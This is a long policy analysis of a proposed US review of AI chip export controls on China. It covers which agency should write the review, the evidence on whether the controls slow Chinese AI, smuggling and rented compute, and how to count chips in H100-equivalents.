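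The least certain step is from better evidence to better decisions. A phone call from Nvidia's chief executive preceded the H200 decision, and trade talks preceded the reversal on chip-design software. An effectiveness report might not have changed either outcome. Officials could also satisfy the duty with bland text, as BIS has with its annual report, and the work could still take staff time away from reviewing licences or writing rules.

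Still, a specific adverse finding is harder to ignore than a general doubt. If INR had reported in November 2025 that the chip limits were holding back Chinese AI, the administration could still have approved the H200, but it would have had to explain why it disagreed with its own analysts. If INR had reported that the limits were mainly helping Huawei, members of Congress who wanted to restore them would have had to explain why they disagreed. This benefit is modest, and it depends on a clear finding that arrives before the decision. A single report due nearly a year after enactment could easily come too late for the next change of policy, which is a reason to require recurring reports.

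### Why both camps can vote for a review

A member can vote for a review without committing to any particular level of control. Members who think the controls work can expect the report to prove it and to expose loopholes, while those who think the controls mainly hurt American companies can expect a list of failures. The bill's opening statement that controls "have impacted" China's chip industry fits both views, since it leaves open whether they held the industry back or spurred it on.

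The cosponsors listed by BillTrack50 come from both groups. Meeks introduced a bill in December 2025 to ban sales of the H200 and other advanced chips to countries of concern. Roll Call reports that Issa voted "present" on the AI OVERWATCH Act in January after telling colleagues that "Congress is not a good regulator". A review fits that view because Congress would ask the questions and leave the regulating to others.

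Rep. Greg Stanton's case combines the two positions. In remarks his office published, he said that China's drive for self-reliance in chips had accelerated since 2022 and threatened American and allied companies, and that the bill aimed to strengthen the controls. A reviewer might find that these two concerns conflict if the strictest controls turned out to encourage Chinese substitutes the most.

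Some supporters of the controls may have reservations. FDD Action urged the committee to pass 15 of the 22 bills it considered on 22 April, and H.R. 8287 was not among them. This does not prove that the group opposes the bill, since it gave no reason and also left out bills that hardly anyone would call weak on China. But a supporter could reasonably worry that opponents of new limits would use a pending review to argue for delay. Opponents also have other arguments. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, for example, Tiahrt (2026) appeals to the interests of the American AI chip industry. So although the 43–0 vote is good evidence that members want information, it is weak evidence that they agree about the controls.

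### Who should write the review

BIS has the licensing records and knows the rules best, but it would be judging its own work. It already does so in its annual report, without offering evidence. The House version of the China AI Power Report Act gives the task to the Commerce Department, which BIS is part of. That would be less of a problem for counting Chinese chips than for judging whether American rules had worked.

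INR, Stanton's choice, has more distance from the rules and access to secret intelligence. It also has some reputation for independence. In 2002 it dissented from most other agencies' judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. But its head is a political appointee who answers to the Secretary of State, and the State Department takes part in licensing decisions and conducts diplomacy with China. INR is also small and would need outside help to assess chip factories or estimate American companies' lost sales.

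The DNI can draw on all the intelligence agencies and has no role in granting chip licences, so the office is well placed to estimate China's chip output or military use of AI. It knows less about American companies' finances. Intelligence analysts, including those at INR, also normally assess foreign countries and avoid judging US policy, but a verdict on export controls would require them to judge US policy as well. The director, like the head of INR, serves a president who may have a strong view on whether the controls work.

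GAO works for Congress, so the president cannot direct its findings. It has audited BIS before and has experience checking whether an agency has set a measurable goal and collected evidence of progress. But it depends on other agencies for most of its data, and it has had more trouble getting information from intelligence agencies than from civilian departments. It would therefore be better at testing an estimate of Huawei's output than at producing one.

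Dividing the work would use these different strengths. The intelligence agencies could estimate Chinese capability, BIS could supply licensing data, and GAO could examine whether the evidence supported the conclusion. H.R. 8287 partly does this by bringing together INR, BIS and the DNI, but it gives GAO no role and sets no procedure for disagreements among the three. "Coordination" might allow BIS to soften criticism of its own rules before Congress saw it. Requiring the review to include dissenting views, as US intelligence estimates commonly do, would make that harder.

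The European Union's 2021 regulation on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses already requires the European Commission to evaluate the regulation between September 2026 and September 2028 and report the main findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. National governments decide most export licences, so most of the licensing decisions under review will not be the Commission's own, although it did propose the regulation. The evaluation covers the system as a whole, not each control separately. A single evaluation five to seven years after adoption may suit a stable legal framework, but US chip limits have changed several times in less than half that period.

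### Public findings and classified evidence

Stanton's bill requires INR to post an unclassified report on the State Department's website and lets it add a classified annex. The China AI Power Report Act also requires an unclassified report with an optional annex, but it does not require anyone to publish it. The House version requires the unclassified part to include past and projected Chinese chip production and the spread of Chinese AI technology abroad. The Senate version makes disclosure of this information subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods, which could let agencies withhold it.

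Publication lets people outside government find mistakes, as the release of the chip licensing records showed. Journalists and researchers could check a published estimate of Huawei's output against company accounts or the chips in finished products. If only the committees saw the estimate, they would have to rely largely on the agencies that produced it.

Secrecy also has advantages. Publishing a precise yield for one Chinese factory might reveal that the United States had a source inside it. A list of the controls that hurt China most would help Beijing decide which foreign products to replace first, and a description of an open loophole would help smugglers. H.R. 8287 requires findings on all of these subjects and lets the head of INR decide what belongs in the annex.

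That discretion could produce a public report with a firm verdict and almost no evidence, which would be little better than the single sentence on national security in BIS's annual report. Congress could limit this risk by requiring the public report to state the purpose against which INR judged each control, the verdict, INR's confidence in it, and a range for each main estimate. Details of individual factories and open loopholes could stay in the secret annex. Members would still need a chance to question INR about the annex, which the briefings in the Senate version of the China AI Power Report Act would provide.

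## What it means for controls to slow another country's AI

Whoever writes an effectiveness review must first decide what it would mean for the controls to have "slowed" Chinese AI. People who argue about them use the word for at least five claims:

- The controls deny Chinese buyers particular chips.
- They reduce China's total compute.
- They raise the price that Chinese developers pay for compute.
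- They delay the date on which Chinese developers reach a given capability.
- They widen the gap between Chinese and American AI.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. The decision to allow H200 sales to China, for example, greatly loosened the limits on which chips China may buy but barely changed how much compute it has. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the change in policy cut the difference in speed between the fastest Nvidia chip barred from China and the fastest it may buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that sales up to the permitted maximum would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% above its projected level for 2026, but Nvidia delivered very few H200s.

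A buyer may also get the same compute at a higher price, for instance by paying a smuggler or by adapting its software to Huawei's chips. The effect depends on whether the buyer can afford that price. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they have income from other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other smaller developers make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money. A price rise that Alibaba could absorb might force a smaller developer to skip a training run.

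Controls delay another country's AI if its models arrive later than they would have without the controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the company expects the time between its major models to increase from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing. China's gap with the United States also depends on American progress, so it can widen or narrow while the effect of the controls stays the same.

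### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They give each country's score on an imaginary index of AI capability when controls begin and two years later.

| | Start | Two years later, without controls | Two years later, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 200 | 170 |
| United States | 120 | 260 | 260 |
| Gap | 20 | 60 | 90 |

The controls delayed China by about seven months. Without them, its score would have doubled in two years, rising by 50 points a year, and would have reached 170 after about 17 months instead of 24. An observer would see only the first and last columns, which show a 70% rise over the two years, and a critic could cite that rise as proof that the controls had failed.

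A supporter could make the opposite mistake and credit the controls with all 70 points by which the gap grew. The controls added 30 of those points, and the other 40 came from fast American progress that would have happened anyway. If American companies had reached 180, the gap would have narrowed from 20 points to 10, even though the controls still set China back 30 points.

### The missing comparison

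The middle column of the table is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the controls. Drug researchers estimate a counterfactual by giving some patients a placebo. Reviewers of chip controls have no such comparison group, so they have to infer what China would have done if it could have bought chips freely after 2022.

The controls have also cut off only part of China's supply, because Chinese companies still use older, smuggled and rented American chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s through 2025, with a middle estimate of about a third of China's total compute. A study's finding that Chinese AI hardly slowed could therefore support dropping the controls, if chips matter less than Washington thought, or enforcing them, if China got the chips anyway.

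Other policies change at the same time. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres took effect while OpenAI and Anthropic were stepping up efforts to stop distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, missed its planned release of the GLM-5.5 model that month. The Business Times reports that the safeguards against distillation were partly responsible and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. A reviewer who attributed the whole delay to the rule would overstate its effect.

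It may be possible to separate the effects of the distillation safeguards from those of the rule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, in which developers refine an existing model. Losing overseas compute, he argues, mainly affects pretraining, the much larger run that gives a new model its basic abilities. If Chan is right, delays to minor updates would point to the safeguards, and later delays to new flagship models would point to the rule. But Beijing's policies also contribute to the shortage. Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make its companies buy domestic chips.

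### Why a yearly review may come too early

Controls on chipmaking machines take longest to show results. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and under American pressure the Netherlands blocked the sale of one to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), China would otherwise have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more since.

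A review in 2020 would have found almost no effect on Chinese chip output, because SMIC would still have been learning to use the machine. The loss grew later, as other chipmakers moved to finer circuits. Chinese substitutes also take years to develop, so an early review could miss a control's harm to American interests as well as its benefit. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the level of leading Western developers.

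A report due within a year of a new control could record cancelled orders, stockpiling and new suppliers, but probably not the eventual change in chip production. Yearly reports would help most if each one also reassessed older controls and revised earlier findings.

### What studies of trade and companies have found

Economists cannot observe how China would have developed without a rule, so they use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares products or companies that the rule affected with similar ones that it did not. If the two groups followed parallel trends before the rule and then diverged, the divergence is an estimate of the rule's effect.

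*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) estimates the effect of four rounds of US export controls from 2020 to 2023. It uses monthly exports from the United States and six other economies to compare products restricted for China with products and destinations that the controls did not cover. US chip exports to China fell by about 21%, the same drop that an export tax of roughly 4% would have caused. A second statistical method put the equivalent tax at about 7%.

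This is the most direct evidence on the recent rules, but it provides little information about AI. The 21% estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be close to zero. Trade statistics also combine AI chips with many ordinary ones, so the average effect could be modest even with a near-total loss of the most advanced products.

The same study found that exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the other economies rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion above the earlier yearly average. The increase became clear after about eight months. European exports rose by 139%, while Taiwan's fell by 38%. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling, since Chinese companies expected the Netherlands and Japan to impose limits too. But it also suggests that when one country restricts exports, its allies can gain the business while the buyer keeps expanding its factories.

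*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared Chinese companies on the Entity List with unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024. On average, listing cut a company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on its solvency. The data do not show whether listed companies moved work to new, unlisted affiliates. If many did, the figures overstate the damage to China as a whole.

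Research on how listing affects a company's innovation has produced conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that listing reduced the number and quality of a company's patents. Albertson and colleagues cite four other papers that found more patenting, research spending or other innovation after listing. American tariffs make these results harder to interpret. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that greater exposure to tariffs lowered Chinese patent filings, so a study that did not account for tariffs could wrongly attribute a decline to export controls.

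Evidence on American suppliers is mainly about the cost of the controls, but lost sales could also slow American progress and so affect the gap between the two countries. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared US companies that supplied newly restricted Chinese customers with similar companies that did not. The affected suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. Over the next three years, these suppliers did not find replacement customers in the US or in friendly countries, while the Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers.

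A reply in CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* accepts that the controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm. But the AI boom was raising demand for chips at the same time, and these companies might have invested even more without the controls. Estimates of much larger losses, such as those in ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), are based on a hypothetical near-complete break with the Chinese market rather than the existing controls.

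None of these studies measures AI capability. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) come closer by examining what AI developers did around four US policy announcements. They counted how often developers copied public language-model software projects to modify them. The weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American one. After the 2022 rule, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute. The timing fits a response to the controls, but Chinese developers might have moved in the same direction anyway as open models improved.

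### Whether controls speed up Chinese chip production

David Sacks and other critics say the controls push China to make its own chips sooner. Chinese production has grown since 2022, but testing this claim requires an estimate of how much China would have produced if it could have kept buying American chips and chipmaking machines.

The critics' best evidence comes from a study of an older rule. In 2006 BIS proposed to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with possible military uses. It dropped 18 after a review and restricted the other 59 in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

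Affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90% in value, and their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55%. The companies' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361% more related patent applications. These effects grew over time, which suggests a lasting change in strategy.

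BIS chose which goods to drop partly by their military value and by whether other countries sold them, so the two groups differed from the start, but their earlier trends were similar enough to make the result credible. The result is harder to apply to AI chips. A patented invention may not become a working product, and a company could patent much more than before while still having worse equipment than it could have imported. Leading chips also depend on machines that China has not yet managed to copy.

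China decided to build a chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. Its national chip fund allocated about $20 billion in a first phase and $28 billion in a second that began in 2019. China's share of world chip production rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, which Bonnet and colleagues link to factories that the government had supported for years. Much of that growth would probably have happened without the controls.

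Limits on chips and limits on chipmaking machines may also push Chinese production in opposite directions. Chip limits send buyers such as Alibaba from Nvidia to Huawei, but machine limits keep SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, from buying ASML's equipment. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. On that view, the controls as a whole have held Chinese production down, even if the limits on Nvidia's sales have raised demand for Chinese chips. Reviewing each control separately, as H.R. 8287 would require, could detect this difference, which a single verdict on all the controls would hide.

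Gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines may also explain part of the growth in China's chip output. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimate that China's several hundred older lithography machines can print millions of high-end chips in 2026. They want the United States and its allies to restrict sales and servicing of these machines. If they are right, the machine controls would need to be tightened, which is the opposite of what critics propose.

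Both sides can also cite plausible figures on the size of the Chinese industry. Hindustan Times reports a UBS estimate that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. CFR, a think tank that favours the controls, calculates that Huawei would produce only about 2% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output. These estimates are compatible because the first covers only the Chinese market, while the second compares Huawei with Nvidia worldwide.

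There is strong evidence that controls make Chinese companies look for substitutes, but only weak evidence that they have increased China's total supply of advanced chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who expect tighter controls both to limit access to advanced computing and to speed the move to domestic chips.

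### Converting lost compute into months

To estimate delay, analysts usually work out roughly how much compute a rule takes away, then use the past relationship between compute and model performance to convert that loss into time.

Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, summarises one such conversion by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should put US models about 13 months ahead. The actual lead was about six and a half months, and the institute attributed the difference to distillation. The lead could also be shorter than predicted because Chinese developers have better methods, or more smuggled chips, than the institute assumed.

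A factor of sixteen is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, that time is a little over three months. Losing a third of its compute would then set China back by about two months. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a figure of six months for the November 2026 rule, three times as long, although it also estimates that rented overseas chips supply about a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models.

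The two figures could both be right. Without the rule, China might have rented more chips each year, in which case the rule takes away future growth as well as present capacity. ChinaTalk also describes its result as months of "compute lead", and falling six months behind in chips need not mean falling six months behind in models. Its estimate assumes that the rule is enforced, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. Such calculations are useful for comparing policies, but they depend so heavily on assumptions that a review should publish a range and explain how it converted compute into months.

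### DeepSeek as the hard case

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that DeepSeek put its training cost at only $6 million and that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The controls had been in place for more than two years, so many people concluded that they had failed.

Sceptics think the controls may even have helped Chinese developers. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that scarcity forced them to become more efficient, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Chan made a milder version of this argument in testimony to Congress in April 2026, listing limited compute and capital among the reasons China concentrates on efficient models and wide adoption.

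Supporters reply that R1 was a test of a badly designed rule, since DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which the 2022 limits still allowed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the company had also reportedly acquired 20,000 A100s before the controls tightened. Heim expected the controls' effect to appear later, when training needed far more chips or when DeepSeek had to serve many users. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* suggests that without the controls China might already have been ahead.

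Supporters of the controls cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After releasing R1, DeepSeek restricted access to its service, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers.

Sceptics have to assume that DeepSeek would not have found its efficient methods if it had owned more chips. That is doubtful, because developers with plenty of chips also benefit from efficiency. A method that halves the compute a model needs lets them train a larger model with the same chips. Supporters have to assume that more chips would have made DeepSeek's models much better. Liang's complaint makes this plausible but does not show how much better they would have been.

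The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), a testing body within the Commerce Department, found that a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. But supporters can still credit the controls with the eight-month lag, while critics can call it a small effect for three and a half years of restrictions. Some or all of the lag might have existed without the controls, since American companies spend far more on AI.

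Heim's prediction that the gap would widen is easier to check. Nearly two years later, 80,000 Hours still puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind, so the controls have not yet produced the large gap that some supporters expected. Smuggling, rented chips and distillation may explain why. The November 2026 rule and the distillation safeguards now restrict two of these. If the government enforces the rule and Chinese developers still release comparable models on their old schedule through 2027, the argument that compute limits slow them will be much weaker.

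## What a review could measure

Chip controls slow Chinese AI only if fewer or slower chips reach Chinese companies, leaving them with less compute and so weaker models or fewer users. A reviewer can try to measure each step, as well as what the controls cost American companies. Some of the figures are good, such as the sales that chipmakers report to investors, but others, such as estimates of smuggling, could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

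### Counting chips in a common unit

Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, has already used a supply figure to argue against the chip measures in the defence bill. He wrote in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The figure comes from the market research firm IDC, whose report Reuters saw. According to Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44% over the same period, to 678,000. That left Nvidia with 34% of the market and Huawei with 28%.

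IDC counted chips, which differ greatly in speed. To add them up, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each model's speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. The research group Epoch AI normally compares speeds on 8-bit numbers. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so each Ascend 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. Dividing one chip's TPP by the other's would give the same ratio. The older Ascend 910C does not support the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. A 910C counts as about 0.768 of an H100, based on the totals in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

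The table applies these ratios to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor but different memory.

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.768 | 330,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.58 (average) | 871,000 |

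The sum is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips convert to 23 million H100-equivalents, because its current models are much faster than the H100. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute. By May, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If these were all H200s, they would provide roughly as much compute as Huawei's output for the whole year.

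IDC's market shares are based on chip counts, but chips vary widely in computing power. Huawei's 572,000 chips would amount to about 289,000 H100-equivalents if they were all 950s and 439,000 if they were all 910Cs. Nvidia's 678,000 would amount to about 100,000 if they were all H20s, at 0.15 each, and 1.7 million if they were all smuggled B200s, a newer model worth about 2.5 each. IDC did not say which products it had counted or whether it had included smuggled ones. Few can have been licensed H200s, since Nvidia delivered very few of those. So the shares do not show which company supplied more computing power to China, and they cannot support Tiahrt's argument on their own.

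Research firms also define the market differently. DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. IDC's count is probably higher because it included slower models. A reviewer who compared IDC's 2025 figure with DIGITIMES' 2026 figure would report growth of 28%.

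H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory speed. A chip must reread the model's numbers from memory for each piece of text it produces, so memory speed often limits how many users it can serve. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better for running models. The 950PR and 950DT have the same H100-equivalent score, although the 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast. A review should therefore publish a second total for memory speed. Counting only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output in 2028 will be about 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed and 3.2% by memory speed.

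Neither total accounts for software. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Factory yield and memory supply

A factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, determines how many working chips it can make from a given number of silicon wafers. No reliable public figure exists for SMIC's yield. The Senate version of the China AI Power Report Act would require a yield estimate for each Chinese factory that makes AI chips and a comparison with other companies' yields.

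A yield figure means little without the chip's size, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² AI processor would have a yield of 12%.

Huawei shrank each of the two processors in its AI chip from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change alone would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. A reviewer who saw only the yields might conclude that SMIC's manufacturing had improved. Defects per square centimetre would be a better measure, though no easier to obtain.

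AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Analysts estimate supply from the number of wafers that memory makers devote to HBM each month and the share of finished stacks that work. Epoch AI uses estimates that China's largest memory maker, CXMT, will expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. On that basis, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028.

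Stockpiles can hide a shortage for years. In late 2024, Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US limits took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in the table use Chinese-made HBM, while the 750,000 950PRs appear to use slower, ordinary memory. Huawei's chip output nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026 while the company was using up memory it could not easily replace. A review should also estimate how many chips China could make without stockpiled foreign HBM.

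### Legal and smuggled imports

Legal imports are the best-measured part of supply because the sellers are public companies. ChinaTalk estimates the total so far at a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of that, or 224,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI values China's H20 purchases at almost $18 billion, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. Buyers presumably paid this much per unit of compute because they wanted the H20's memory, so imports look far larger in dollars than in compute.

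Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled, with 660,000 as the middle value. It combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say left legal channels, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells.

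Nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI assumed somewhere between 10% and 80%, with 25% as the middle value. If all the allegations were true, 300,000 detected H100-equivalents would mean a total of 375,000 at an 80% detection rate and 3 million at 10%. Evidence from sellers narrows this range but is also uncertain. CNAS (2025), a think tank's study of smuggling in 2024, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

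A review could also check customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, although customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently. C4ADS, a research organisation that traces illicit trade, found diverted chips in six months of government records and says its count is almost certainly too low (C4ADS 2026).

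Better enforcement can make smuggling look worse by uncovering earlier shipments. When US prosecutors announced the case involving the server maker Supermicro, ChinaTalk raised its middle estimate of smuggled chips for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. A yearly review would need to count smuggled chips in the year they moved and correct its earlier figures when new cases emerge.

The government could also collect better evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that BIS's export records show cumulative shipments, not what is in a data centre today. Inspections help, but the Supermicro defendants allegedly filled a site with dummy servers with copied serial numbers. The paper rates highly a remote test in which a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels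 faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Regular tests would count the chips that had stopped responding, which is much closer to measuring smuggling than anything now available. They would not cover chips in transit or in warehouses.

### Compute that Chinese companies can use

A review could add up chips from all sources to measure the total compute that Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's estimate of this total, in H100-equivalents, mostly covers chips acquired by the end of 2025.

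| Source | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A 90% range is one that the analyst thinks has a nine in ten chance of containing the true value. ChinaTalk produced the ranges for smuggled and rented chips with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked a plausible value for each unknown, calculated the result and repeated this 200,000 times. The middle 90% of the results form the range. The results depend on the analyst's assumptions, and running the simulation does not correct a bad one.

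The range for the total appears too wide. It matches the sum of the four low ends and the sum of the four high ends, but all four estimates are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If their errors are independent, the 90% range is roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. Some errors are probably shared, since the same evidence can affect more than one row, so the right range is likely wider than that but narrower than the current one. A review should calculate the range for the total directly and avoid reporting a trend when the year-to-year change is small compared with that range.

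ChinaTalk also worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models, and again got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It compared the two results only after finishing both, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the second estimate depends heavily on the share of China's chips that are working at any moment. ChinaTalk assumed 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%, and each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000.

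Counting individual data centres is slower but easier to check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. This method misses any site that analysts have not found, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat a similar set of Chinese data as a lower bound. Estimates from chip sales overcount the chips in use, because some have not been installed and others have worn out.

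Rented compute is the largest item in the table and the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, using tender documents and press reports, then multiplied the total to allow for unknown ones. All four major American cloud companies declined to say how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* provides a rough check by estimating that about 9 million H100-equivalents were commercially available to rent. ChinaTalk's middle figure would be 11% of that, which is plausible.

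Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Carnegie's finding is more convincing, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building. A review that left out rented chips would therefore miss much of the computing power that matters most for leading models.

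The November 2026 rule should improve the data, because licence applications for large data centres will give BIS information it previously lacked. BIS will still have no data on smaller rentals, so a drop in the recorded total could mean that customers have moved to smaller operators.

### China's share and the risk of double counting

China has about 5%, 10% or 14% of the world's AI compute, depending on what counts as China's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI also estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is now located in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is 14% of a world total of about 20 million.

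A supporter of the controls could cite the 5% as proof that they work, and someone who wants tighter limits could cite the 14% as proof of loopholes. The share that Chinese developers can use is the most relevant for judging what they can do, while the share located in China is better for judging what the country would keep if the United States cut off its access to foreign data centres.

Rented chips are easy to count twice. Suppose American companies own 14 million H100-equivalents and rent 1 million of them to Chinese companies, which own another 1.8 million. American companies then have 13 million left for other customers, and Chinese companies can use 2.8 million, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. A reviewer who counts the rented chips on both sides would get 5 to 1, and one who counts only ownership would get 7.8 to 1. These figures are simplified but close to the real estimates.

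The same chips can also appear twice in China's total. The Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia could locate about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled. If some of those are in another Malaysian building where Chinese customers rent chips, an analyst could count them as both smuggled and rented.

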